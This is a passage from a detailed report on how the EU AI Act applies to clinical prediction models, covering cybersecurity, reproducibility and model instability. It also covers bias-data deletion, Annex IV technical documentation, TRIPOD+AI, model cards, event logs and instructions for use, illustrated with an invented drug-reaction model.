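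The Omnibus appears to make it easier to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under its new Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system counts as compliant with those requirements if it falls within the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), and meets certain conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements.

Article 2(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products to which the MDR or IVDR applies, because those regulations already address cybersecurity. Most clinical prediction models fall under this exclusion, so their providers can't rely on that Act to show that they meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. They have to show this directly, drawing on the work they do for the device rules. Providers of high-risk products that are not devices, such as commercial software that prices health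 insurance, could rely on the Cyber Resilience Act for cybersecurity, but would still have to show that the model is accurate and robust.

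## Reproducibility of the data set, the model and the results

In its test, the drug-reaction model detected 83% of reactions. A notified body or a hospital has more reason to believe that figure if somebody else can obtain it too. Researchers call this reproducibility, but they use the word for several properties, and a pipeline can have one without the others.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and replicating

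| Notion | What stays the same | Example for the drug-reaction model |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code and data | A colleague runs the stored code on the stored test set and again counts 415 alerts among 500 reactions |
| Rebuild | Source records and written description | Another team writes its own code from the description and tries to arrive at the same 10,000 admissions and the same results |
| Replication | The question | A team elsewhere studies its own patients and reaches the same finding |

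*Reproducibility of published model-based cancer drug cost-effectiveness analyses*, a study protocol, separates the first two in a similar way. It calls a study "computationally reproducible" if outsiders have the model or code they need to reproduce the results, and "recreate reproducible" if the study's description is enough to reproduce them without the model or code.

A rerun usually fails because of a technical problem, and a rebuild usually fails because the description is incomplete. A replication may fail even if nobody made a mistake, because the new patients may differ from the original ones.

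Replication and reproducibility are easy to confuse. *Serum uric acid variability and short-term mortality in chronic kidney disease* found that patients in a Wuhan cohort whose uric acid fluctuated more were more likely to die. The researchers then found the same association among 5,350 critically ill patients in MIMIC-IV, the current version of the Boston database. They call this second analysis a replication, the term used in the table, but also write that it demonstrates "reproducibility". They note that it does not establish the association for patients outside hospital.

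### Reproducible and wrong

An exact rerun of a pipeline repeats any errors in it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, demonstrated this with leakage. They used the EHR2Trace software, which converts health records into standard formats, on data from 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients and trained logistic regressions to predict, six hours after admission, whether a patient would die by the day after discharge. In one version, they deliberately backdated all diagnosis codes from the stay to admission.

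| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated codes | Backdated codes | 0.965 |
| Backdated codes | Only information available at hour six | 0.642 |
| Only information available at hour six | Only information available at hour six | 0.829 |

Anyone who reran the backdated version would get 0.965 again. A team that rebuilt it from an accurate description probably would too, and another hospital that backdated its own codes might well get a similarly high score. The error only becomes visible when someone tests the model on correctly timed data. The experiment also shows that leakage harms the model as well as the test. The model trained on backdated codes did much worse on realistic data than the one trained without them, because it had learned to rely on codes that do not exist yet at hour six.

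A reproducible result can also be incomplete. *The C-index illusion* (2026) refitted three published survival models, which predict the time until an event, as closely as the published text allowed. All three came close enough to the reported ranking scores to meet a criterion that the researchers acknowledge setting after they saw the results. But reproducing a ranking score does not detect the paper's main concern, which is models that discriminate well but are not calibrated.

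Reproducibility is still worth having because it lets other people find errors. In *Perfectly predicting ICU length of stay*, Ramachandra, Vandewiele and colleagues (2022) reproduced a published model that seemed to predict length of stay perfectly, and judged it too good to be true. They released their code so that others could check their criticism.

### Does the Act require reproducibility?

The 2019 ethics guidelines name reproducibility explicitly, under technical robustness and safety. By this the expert group meant that an AI experiment should behave the same way when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Articles 8 to 15 of the Act do not mention it, so a duty would have to follow from other provisions. The argument for one has four premises:

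1. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle.
2. The technical documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities and notified bodies the information to assess it, under Article 11(1) as amended by the European Parliament and Council. Annex IV includes test logs in that documentation, as well as test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed.
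3. Outsiders may look behind the documents. Article 43(3) applies parts of Annex VII to medical devices, and these let a notified body obtain the training, validation and testing data where relevant, demand further tests or run its own. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which supervise products already on sale, access to data and documentation, and to source code under stricter conditions.
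4. If nobody can obtain a test result again from the same model and data, the result does not demonstrate accuracy.

Together, the four premises would imply that a provider must be able to repeat its tests. The first three are in the Act, but the fourth is not, and a provider could reject it. Car manufacturers, for example, document crash tests that they cannot repeat on the same car. The provider could argue that a signed log is evidence of what happened on the day of the test, and that "consistent performance" refers to the finished system. A frozen model gives the same patient the same risk every time, whether or not a second training run would produce the same model. A power to inspect data is also different from a duty to keep them for ever. Finally, lawmakers did not use the word "reproducible" in Articles 8 to 15. They did use it in the Omnibus, though in a different sense, in the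 new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent.

The crash-test comparison is weaker for software, because rerunning a stored model on stored data takes almost no effort. A provider that can't do this has probably lost track of which model or data it tested, and a notified body would be right to ask why. There is therefore a fairly strong case for requiring that providers can rerun the final test. The case is weaker for rebuilding the data set from hospital records, and weakest for retraining the model to exactly the same parameters, since the provider can keep the version that passed. Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the Act addresses, but that phrase hardly covers the training process.

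A provider that plans to retrain its model every year has a practical reason to go further on reproducibility than the law requires. If next year's model differs from this year's, the provider needs to know whether the difference comes from changes in the patients or from variation between training runs.

### Attempts to rebuild published studies

In the best-known attempt to reproduce clinical prediction studies, *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) took 28 published studies that had predicted death among MIMIC patients, with 38 experiments between them, and tried to select the same patients from the descriptions. They used the same source of data, so the numbers of patients should have matched. In half of the experiments, their sample was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the study reported 10,202 patients and they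 selected 21,969.

Papers often omitted a selection rule because it seemed obvious. One study reported that 12% of patients died within a year, but the reconstructed data set showed almost 25%. Johnson and colleagues think such studies excluded patients who died in hospital but did not report doing so. One of the closest matches (10,066 patients against 10,696) was for a study whose selection rules were described at length in a doctoral thesis. Only three of the 28 papers had open code.

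The researchers also trained two simple models on each rebuilt data set, without tuning them. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did at least as well as the best published model in 82% of comparisons, and logistic regression did so in 64%. This suggests that careful data extraction matters as much as clever modelling, but the comparison is loose because the original and rebuilt data sets often contained different patients. The study is also limited because the researchers did not contact the original teams and used MIMIC-III even for studies based on the older MIMIC-II. They excluded two studies whose selection rules were too complex to rebuild, so reproducibility was slightly worse than their figures show.

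More recent evidence is patchy. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) reports that unclear data preparation and inconsistent patient selection still hinder reproduction, but its figure of 25% appears to be the 2017 figure. Code sharing seems to have improved. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* found public code for 34 of 86 studies (40%), although these were a different kind of study. In *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension*, a review of published models, only four of 17 studies gave enough information to calculate a patient's risk, while eight gave part of it and five gave too little. Most of the machine-learning models were published without code or a usable version of the model.

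Having the code does not guarantee a successful rerun. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes a journal's check of 24 political science papers it published. Only four ran easily without errors, and 58% gave results that differed from the reported ones.

In a neighbouring field, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to reproduce the findings of 20 papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. Their study, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, divided these findings into 2,190 claims. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, where a number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. Another 3.5% were within 10%. The share of claims reproduced ranged from 53.3% to 99.5% across the papers.

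Of the 420 claims that the agent failed to reproduce, 251 (60%) failed because of problems with the data, mostly that the original data were no longer available. Another 47 failed because of incomplete descriptions, 28 because the agent had to substitute for software it could not use, and 48 because the agent made mistakes. The papers tested mostly report cancer rates and survival, which are simpler to recalculate than a prediction model with dozens of inputs, and Liu and colleagues concentrated on studies whose data they could still largely recover. The agent would therefore probably reproduce a smaller share of claims about hospital models. The method matters more than the reproduction rate because an agent can rebuild a study far more cheaply than a team of researchers, and a provider could use one to test its own description before a notified body reads it.

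### Where the differences come from

The data themselves change. When SEER dropped the Detroit registry from its releases in April 2022, researchers could no longer recover some of the patient groups in older studies. MIMIC-II took admission times from the intensive care system, while MIMIC-III took them from the hospital's administrative system. Most times changed by no more than a few hours, but that is enough to put a patient above or below a minimum length of stay. Live hospital records change every day as staff correct values and add late codes. If the drug-reaction team reran its extraction code three months later, it would probably find a few more reactions.

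Rules for selecting patients can be ambiguous. With "adults who stay for at least 24 hours", the 24 hours could start in the emergency department or on the ward. Johnson and colleagues had a similar problem with "medical intensive care patients", which can mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of its doctors. They found "at least one heart rate measurement" a far more useful rule than "no missing data".

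Code lists cause differences that are harder to see. A team that defines major bleeding by 40 diagnosis codes will find fewer cases than one that uses 55, and both may write only "major bleeding" in their paper. Countries also revise their codes, so an old list can miss new ones. Drug names must also be matched to standard codes. EHR2Trace matched 129 of 139 free-text drug names that a reviewer had coded, and 93.8% of those matches were the same as the reviewer's.

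Many training methods involve chance. A neural network starts from random parameters and processes the patients' data in random order, and the software derives both from a number called the seed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained models 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients, changing only the seed. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of the predictions from their larger neural network spanned 13.7 percentage points on average. For logistic regression, the span was 8.3 points with a training method that involved randomness and zero with one that did not.

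Software versions matter because updates can change default settings, rounding or the random numbers generated from a seed. *The reliability of replications* notes that supposedly identical data sometimes differ because of the program or version that reads them. The problem is worse if part of the pipeline runs on somebody else's computers. For example, the supplier of a commercial language model that extracts symptoms from nursing notes can change the model at any time. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) therefore stores the prompts and outputs of such models so that others can recalculate the results without calling the models again, and it treats any new call as a replication attempt.

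Hardware usually has the smallest effect. Computers round after every step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums between thousands of units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. In a finished model, a difference this small matters only if a patient's risk lies exactly on the alert threshold. When a neural network is trained, however, the difference can grow over millions of steps and produce a noticeably different model.

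### Model instability

Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, but the result still depends on which patients happened to be in the data. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) measured how much the result can vary for this reason.

They illustrate this with a simulation in which one input predicts the outcome and ten others are noise. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 patients, used the same method to develop a model from each, and applied all 1,000 models to one new patient with a true risk of about 50%. The predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 patients per sample, predictions for such a patient still varied by about ten percentage points in either direction.

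A model's predictions can be stable on average but vary for individuals. Riley and Collins distinguish stability in the average predicted risk, the distribution of risks, the risks in subgroups and the risk of each individual. In their simulation, a sample of 385 patients, which met the recommended minimum size, kept the average risk and overall calibration fairly stable, but predictions for individuals still varied a great deal.

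A developer has only one data set but can imitate others by resampling it, as in bootstrap correction. The developer builds a new model from each of at least 200 resampled data sets, uses each model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data, and compares these predictions with those of the original model.

The average difference for patient i, where p̂ᵢ is the original prediction and p̂_bi the prediction from the b-th of B new models, is:

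MAPEᵢ = (1/B) × Σ |p̂_bi − p̂ᵢ|

Riley and Collins applied this to GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. All the models in the table used the same seven inputs.

| Model | Patients | Average difference, in percentage points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 0.3 | At most 2 points for any patient |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 3.0 | A predicted 50% could have been 10% to 80% |
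| Logistic regression with a penalty against overfitting | 752 | 1.9 | A predicted 40% could have been 20% to 60% |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 4.7 | A predicted 10% could have been 0% to 50% |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 1.9 | Similar to penalised regression |

The number of patients, 752, again matches the recommended minimum. The two random forests show how much the results depend on a single setting that many papers do not report.

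Miller and Blume measure how this affects decisions by calculating the share of all pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether a patient is above the threshold. If 70 out of 100 versions of the drug-reaction model would raise an alert for a patient, then 70 × 30 = 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, or 42%, and whether a pharmacist reviews that patient depends largely on chance.

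According to their abstract, changing only the seed can cause as much variation as changing the patients. In their own figures, however, changing the patients causes more variation, at least in small samples. For the neural network and patients above, new samples of 500 patients produced a span of 49 points, more than three times the 13.7 points from changing the seed alone.

A patient's predicted risk can be unstable without changing the decision. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a predicted risk of 20% could have received anything from 10% to 30%, but would still have been classified as high risk because the threshold was 8%. A model can also be stable but poor, such as one that gives every patient the average risk. A provider should therefore weigh stability against accuracy, and look most closely at patients near the threshold.

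The surest way to reduce instability is to use data from more patients. It also helps to use simpler models or to average many models. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a training method for the same purpose.

### Remedies and what they leave open

A common data model gives different hospitals the same tables and codes. OMOP is the most widely used one for research. Once each hospital has translated its records into OMOP, the same extraction code can run at all of them, so rebuilding a data set takes much less guesswork.

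The translation can lose information, however. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared a published OMOP version of 100 MIMIC-IV patients with their own conversion, EHR2Trace. The published version put all drug records under one type, so it did not distinguish drugs that a doctor ordered from drugs that a nurse gave. The drug-reaction model could therefore count a blood thinner that the patient never received. The published version also had no separate field for when a result became available, which developers need to prevent leakage. However, it assigned standard codes to 98.3% of its rows, compared with 18.9% for EHR2Trace. A shared program that searches for standard codes would miss most of the EHR2Trace rows. A newer format, the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), stores each patient's history as a simple sequence of events and can keep the local codes, but somebody has to deal with those codes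 later.

In declarative extraction, the team writes down what data it wants, in a form that software can execute, rather than how to get it. An entry might read "latest creatinine before hour 24, in micromoles per litre". The team can use a single file of these entries to prepare both the training data and the live inputs on the ward, so the two can't start to differ unnoticed. The file also replaces the usual emails between doctors, data scientists and database staff, where many undocumented rules originate. But an explicit rule can still be wrong, and a diagnosis code may mean something different in another hospital.

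Versioning saves every state of the code and data so that the team can return to the one it tested. Software checks that a file is unchanged by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. Yang, Wang and colleagues built a synthetic data set four times, changing the order of the inputs and the number of parallel processes, and got the same 60 files each time. To rebuild its own data set exactly, a hospital has to store large snapshots of sensitive records, and data protection law limits how long it may keep them.

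Containers package the code with the exact versions of all the software it needs. They do not control the hardware. Old software also accumulates known security holes, so a provider should keep the original container for reruns in an isolated environment and not leave it running on the hospital network.

A team that pre-registers its protocol publishes how it will select patients, define the outcome and analyse the data before it sees the results. This makes it harder to pick the version of the study with the best results, and it gives others a description they can use to reproduce the study. Health records nearly always contain surprises that force changes to the protocol, so the team also has to record each change and the reason for it.

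If outsiders are not allowed to see the records, the team can publish synthetic data, meaning artificial patients that resemble the real ones. *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026) recommends this or summary statistics for restricted data, along with the selection scripts and the exact number of patients left after each exclusion. Outsiders can then check that the code runs and matches its description, but they cannot confirm the 83%, because the relationships between inputs and outcomes will not be quite the same in the artificial patients.

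Researchers can also use shared benchmarks to compare methods. In *From Research to Certification with Data-Driven Medical Decision Support Systems*, a seminar report by Santos-Rodriguez, Sokol and colleagues, Robin van de Water presents YAIB, a framework with predefined tasks, such as predicting sepsis, on several open intensive care databases. A provider still has to show that its own model works on its intended patients.

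### When the law requires deletion

Reproducibility requires keeping data, but data protection law generally requires deleting them once they have served their purpose. The conflict is greatest under Article 4a, which requires providers to delete the sensitive data they used for bias correction.

Suppose the company obtains patients' ethnic origin from a hospital that records it. It finds that the drug-reaction model misses too many reactions in one minority and improves the model. In the final test, the model detects 98 of 120 reactions in that group, or 82%. The company then deletes the data on ethnic origin. If a notified body asks to see the test again a year later, or the company retrains the model and wants to know whether the bias has returned, neither can repeat the test.

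The deletion duty in Article 4a conflicts with reproducibility only for the comparison between ethnic groups. The duty covers the sensitive data that the company processed to deal with bias, and the company cannot repeat the comparison without that data. The duty does not cover records that the company lawfully keeps on another basis, so the company can keep the rest of the test set and reproduce the overall result of 83%.

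Outside checks are difficult even before deletion, because another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Read literally, this could exclude a notified body, although Annex VII gives it access to test data. The European Parliament and Council did not say which rule prevails. It is also unclear when a bias counts as corrected. A provider could argue that correction continues for as long as it monitors the model, but then the duty to delete would hardly ever take effect. It seems more reasonable to treat the bias as corrected once a test has confirmed the improvement, which at least keeps the data available for that test.

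There are several ways to preserve some of the evidence:

| Way round | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the counts for each group | Others can recalculate the 82% and its 95% interval (74% to 88%) | Nobody can check the counts or test a new model on the same patients, and small counts may identify someone |
| Have a second analyst rerun the test before deletion | Confirmation that the code and data gave the reported result | Later checks, and some independence if the analyst works for the provider |
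| Keep the code and the hashes of the deleted files | The exact method, and proof of which file the team used if another lawful copy exists | Any way to look inside the files if no copy exists |
| Create synthetic patients before deletion | A way to run the code | The actual result |
| Ask the hospital for new data | A fresh test of the current model | A rerun, since the patients are different |
| Use a rougher indicator, such as the need for an interpreter | A test that the provider may be able to repeat for longer | Precision, because the indicator only partly matches ethnic origin |

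Article 4a allows providers to use real sensitive data to test for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. If a provider's synthetic patient records were good enough to repeat the bias test, they would weaken its case for using real sensitive data in future tests.

Storing the outputs for each patient is also only a partial solution. The researchers did this with their language models, but their patients were synthetic. A file that lists real patients' predicted risks next to their ethnic origin is itself sensitive data, and the company would have to delete it too.

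The most defensible course is probably to have a second analyst rerun the test before deletion, keep the code, the counts and a signed report, and repeat the comparison on new patients whenever the model changes. A notified body would then have to take the original result partly on trust, but it would get newer evidence about the version hospitals use, which matters more to patients than an exact repetition of the old test.

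## Documentation, logs and instructions for use

A notified body has to rely on the provider's records of a test that nobody can repeat. The Act requires four main records for a high-risk system, each for a different reader.

| Record | Main reader | Purpose | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Authorities and notified bodies | Shows that the system meets the requirements | 10 years |
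| Event logs (Article 12) | Whoever monitors the system, at the provider or the hospital | Trace what the system did and when | 6 months |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The hospital, as deployer | Help staff interpret the output and use it properly | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | The provider's own staff, and the notified body | Sets out how the company works and who is responsible | 10 years |

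The retention periods come from Articles 18 and 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* and *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The ten-year period for documentation starts when the system goes on the market or into service. Under the MDR, it starts when the manufacturer places the last device on the market. A company that sells the drug-reaction model for eight years should therefore plan to keep the file for eighteen years.

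### What Annex IV requires

*Article 11* requires the technical documentation to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points. The last column of the table is a rough judgement about a typical university or hospital team.

| Point | Contents | What a prediction team usually has |
|---|---|---|
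| 1 | Purpose, versions, hardware, user interface, instructions for use | The purpose, but little of the rest |
| 2 | Development methods, design choices, data, oversight measures, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Most of the material on data and methods, but seldom signed test reports or planned changes |
| 3 | Capabilities and limitations, including accuracy for specific groups and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Overall accuracy, and sometimes accuracy by group |
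| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | The metrics, often without the reasons |
| 5 | The risk management system | Nothing |
| 6 | Changes during the system's life | A history of the code |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or other solutions | Nothing |
| 8 | The EU declaration of conformity | Nothing |
| 9 | The monitoring system and plan | Nothing |

A company that already makes medical devices will have more of this, since the MDR also requires risk management and monitoring.

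Research teams have a good starting point, because hospitals require paperwork before they release patient data. *Clinical acceptance criteria* (Boonstra and Haitjema, 2023) collects the local requirements for a European project on cardiology data. All six partner institutions that gave details required a study protocol, and four required a data protection impact assessment. The paper also lists topics for a model's technical documentation, such as variable definitions, selection rules, missing data and measures against overfitting. This list overlaps heavily with point 2 of Annex IV, but it does not mention hardware, planned changes or signed test reports.

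Point 2 covers the rationale for key design choices and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements, such as the value judgement behind the drug-reaction model's alert threshold. Reasons are harder to reconstruct than facts. If nobody records them at the time, somebody will have to reconstruct them years later, perhaps after the people who made the decision have left.

The provider must also describe any tools or trained models that it took from others. If it uses another firm's commercial software to extract symptoms from nursing notes, for example, Article 25(4), as amended, requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty does not bind people who publish free, open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that uses an exempt tool may therefore have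 to document it without help from its developers.

### Comparison with TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist of what an article on developing or evaluating a prediction model should report, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. Gary Collins and others published it in the *BMJ* in 2024 to replace a checklist from 2015. It covers only reporting; a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, is used to judge the quality of the study.

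| Subject | Annex IV | TRIPOD+AI item | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended users | Points 1 and 2 | 3 | Nearly everything |
| Source and selection of patients | Point 2 | 5, 6, 20 | Everything, and the checklist is more exact |
| Data preparation, outcome and predictors | Point 2 | 7 to 9 | Nearly everything |
| Sample size and missing data | Not named | 10, 11 | Useful evidence that the Act does not expressly require |
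| Model building | Point 2 | 12 | Most of it, but the Act adds trade-offs and computing resources |
| Performance, including by group | Points 2 to 4 | 12, 23 | The results, but the Act adds signed and dated test reports |
| The full model | "General logic" only | 22 | More than the Act requires |
| Handling of poor inputs, and users' expertise | Points 2 and 3 | 27 | Part of the material on oversight |
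| Hardware, interface and cybersecurity | Points 1 and 2 | None | Nothing |
| Risk management, planned changes and monitoring | Points 2, 5, 6 and 9 | None | Nothing |
| Standards and declaration of conformity | Points 7 and 8 | None | Nothing |
| Funding, protocol, registration, and access to data and code | None | 18 | Not needed for the file |
| Involvement of patients and the public | None | 19 | Not needed for the file |

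A team that has followed the checklist has therefore written much of points 2 to 4, but hardly anything about the model as a product. The checklist also includes a justification of the sample size, which Annex IV does not expressly require, although too few patients make the predictions unstable. A notified body could still ask for one, because the documentation has to demonstrate that the model is accurate.

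The two texts also differ in who may read the resulting document. An article is public, and under item 22 it should give enough detail for others to calculate a new patient's risk, or state what restricts access. The technical documentation goes to authorities and notified bodies, and a hospital that buys a model has no general right to see that documentation. A provider that also publishes a TRIPOD+AI report therefore gives its customers far more information than the Act requires.

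### How completely published models are described

Most articles fall well short of the checklist. Constanza Andaur Navarro and others (2022) used the 2015 version to assess 152 articles from 2018 and 2019 on prediction models built with machine learning. The median article fully reported 38.7% of the items that applied to it.

| Item | Articles that reported it fully |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | 98.0% |
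| Performance of the model | 5.9% |
| The model itself | 5.2% |
| Flow of patients through the study | 3.9% |

The scoring behind these percentages is strict, because an item with several parts counts only if the article reports all of them. Even so, the items an outsider needs most seem to be the ones most often incomplete. If an article doesn't report the flow of patients, for example, an outsider can't tell whether a rebuilt data set matches the original. The review of models for cognitive impairment described earlier found the same weakness.

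There is little sign that the 2015 checklist solved the problem. Pauline Heus and others (2018) examined 146 articles from 2014, before the checklist existed, and found that they reported a median of 44% of the items it later included. The comparison with later articles is loose, because the 2014 articles came from leading journals and mostly used older statistical methods. Articles that follow the 2024 version may be better, but experience with the 2015 version suggests that publishing a checklist is not enough unless editors enforce it.

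Because of poor reporting, a company that wants to turn a published model into a product usually cannot complete point 2 of Annex IV from the article alone. It also needs the original team's protocol, code and notes, and should ask for them before the team disperses.

### Datasheets and model cards

Computer scientists have developed two shorter formats. Timnit Gebru and others proposed one of them, the datasheet, in which the creators of a data set answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, preparation, uses, distribution and maintenance. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its characteristics. Annex IV also uses the word "datasheets" for its description of training data, but it does not prescribe these questions.

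In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and others proposed the model card, a document of a page or two that states a model's intended use, describes the data and metrics, and reports performance for different groups of people. For the drug-reaction model, the model card would give the sensitivity by age group. A datasheet would describe the hospital's admissions and how the team inferred reactions from codes and antidote orders.

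Both formats help a reader who has ten minutes, and a provider can reuse their contents in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. However, people usually fill them in by hand after the work is done, so they can contain errors or become outdated when the model changes. The general versions also leave out matters important in medicine. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) mentions the removal of identifying details, how clinicians assign labels, and why values are missing.

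### Generating documentation from the pipeline

Software can record many of these facts while the pipeline runs. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Passport*, describe a framework for this and a tool called AIPassport that implements it. The developer splits the pipeline into separate scripts and lists the inputs, outputs and settings of each in a configuration file. When the pipeline runs, the tool works through these steps:

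1. It copies the description of the data set from a catalogue that follows a European standard for health data.
2. It records the settings, software versions and results of each stage.
3. It stores a hash of each script and data file, so that a later reader can check that nothing has changed.
4. It gives the developer a template for what software cannot infer, such as the intended purpose, the risk of bias or misuse, and the owner of the model.

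The framework also records who labelled the data and how much experience they had. That would be useful for the drug-reaction model if pharmacists read charts to find reactions.

Kalokyri and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a model that outlines lesions in prostate scans, within a project that had collected data from more than 14,300 patients. They show what the records look like, but they did not measure how much work the tool saved or ask an outsider to audit or rebuild the model from its records. They also did not try the tool on health records, where linking tables and choosing code lists cause much of the difficulty. The tool does not yet monitor models in use. Although they call it open source, only members of the project could access the code when the paper came out.

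Two design choices limit the tool's value as evidence. To save storage, the framework is meant to keep details of the final model, not of every training run. If a team tried fifty settings and kept the best, the passport might not show it. The hashes use MD5, an old method that detects accidental changes but offers little protection against fraud, because an attacker can construct two different files with the same hash.

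Imanov and colleagues' system, TeMLM, has three templates for documenting language models that process clinical notes: a datasheet, a model card and a log of events from extraction to release. The datasheet's mandatory fields include the extraction queries, the unit used to split the data, and checks for leakage. Each event in the log links a data or model version to the code that produced it. A hospital can publish summary statistics and hashes while keeping the detailed logs and patient data to itself.

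TeMLM also measures how complete the documentation is:

C = (number of mandatory fields with a value and a version stamp) / (number of mandatory fields)

A team that fills in 49 of 50 fields gets a C of 98%, even if the missing field is the one that records whether the team split the data by patient. Imanov and colleagues therefore recommend listing the gaps next to the score and releasing a model only when C is 100%.

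The worked example uses 498,000 artificial notes and two tasks, finding identifying details and assigning diagnosis codes. Its performance figures are "illustrative" placeholders that real runs should replace. The example therefore shows what a completed template looks like, but provides no evidence that the templates work in a hospital or help anyone find errors.

The underlying idea is still sound, and a team can use it without either system. Each time it runs, the drug-reaction pipeline could write out the number of patients left after each exclusion, the share of missing values, the software versions and the test results, so that this information always matches the current version. The team would only need to write the parts that require judgement, such as the purpose, the reasons for its choices and the risks.

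### Event logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events relevant to detecting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after launch, and to the hospital's monitoring during use. The European Commission's text gives a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so providers of clinical models have to decide for themselves what to record. *Record Keeping*, a practical guide, suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, changes made by users and any breach of performance limits.

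For each admission, the drug-reaction model could log:

- the time, the model version and a code for the admission
- the inputs, including any that were missing or impossible
- the predicted risk, the threshold and whether the software raised an alert
- the time at which a pharmacist opened the alert, and whether a review followed
- any technical error

The fourth entry covers more than what the software does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging only inputs, outputs and errors is not enough for compliance, because many serious failures come from the way people and systems share the work. Article 12 does not expressly require such entries, but there is a strong practical reason to keep them, because the company needs to know who had a review to tell successful treatment from drift.

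Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the intended purpose, with a minimum of six months. A provider of this model should probably keep them for longer than the minimum, because the team planned to read a sample of charts once a year and a patient may complain several years after a missed reaction. Data protection law favours shorter retention, since the logs contain health data. One compromise is to keep full entries for about two years and only the version, risk and alert after that.

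The provider's duty to keep logs covers only those under its control. If the software runs on the hospital's servers, the hospital may hold all the logs. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, but the contract should specify whether the provider can see the logs when something goes wrong.

### Instructions for use

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is hard to achieve all at once. For the invented model, the core could look like this:

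> This software estimates the risk that an adult inpatient will have a dangerous drug reaction in hospital within seven days. It calculates the risk once, 24 hours after admission, and alerts a pharmacist if the risk is 10% or more. In a test on 10,000 admissions to one hospital, 19% of patients had an alert, and 22% of these alerts were correct. The software predicted 525 reactions, and 500 occurred. Of the 500 patients who had a reaction, 83% had an alert (95% confidence interval 79.5% to 86%). The share was also 83% among the 300 aged 75 or over (78% to 87%) and the 200 under 75 (77% to 88%). It was 78% among the 350 whose reaction staff did not yet suspect (74% to 82%), and 60% among the 20 who needed an interpreter (39% to 78%). The software may miss more reactions in patients who need an interpreter, but the test included too few of them to be sure. About one reaction in six occurred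 in a patient without an alert, so staff should continue routine blood tests whatever the score. A third of patients aged 75 or over who had no reaction had an alert. The test did not count reactions after discharge. Staff should not use the software for children. Results at other hospitals may differ, so each hospital should test the software on its own patients before staff see the risks.

The full instructions must also name the provider and describe planned changes, oversight measures, hardware, maintenance and how to collect logs. They can run to many pages, which is a good reason to put these lines on the first page.

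A provider might want to omit the last two rows of the table from the instructions for use, since Article 13(3) requires performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Point 3 of Annex IV requires the same information in the technical documentation without that qualification, so a notified body could see a weakness that the hospital is not told about. For a model whose errors can be fatal, it is hard to see when these figures would be inappropriate, and a notified body could reasonably insist that the instructions include them.

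### The quality management system

The technical documentation describes one model, while the quality management system describes how the company handles every model. For example, the documentation contains the test report for version 2 of the drug-reaction model. The quality management system states who may release a new version and which tests must come first.

The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 aspects that the written policies must cover. A prediction team will know some of them, such as testing procedures and data management, but others are new to most researchers. These include reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities and setting up a framework that makes named managers and staff responsible for each aspect. Medical device manufacturers can add these aspects to the system they already have under the MDR.

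The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out separate examinations of the quality management system and the technical documentation. This makes sense because a careful company can still produce a weak model, and a talented team without procedures can build an excellent model and then release the wrong version.

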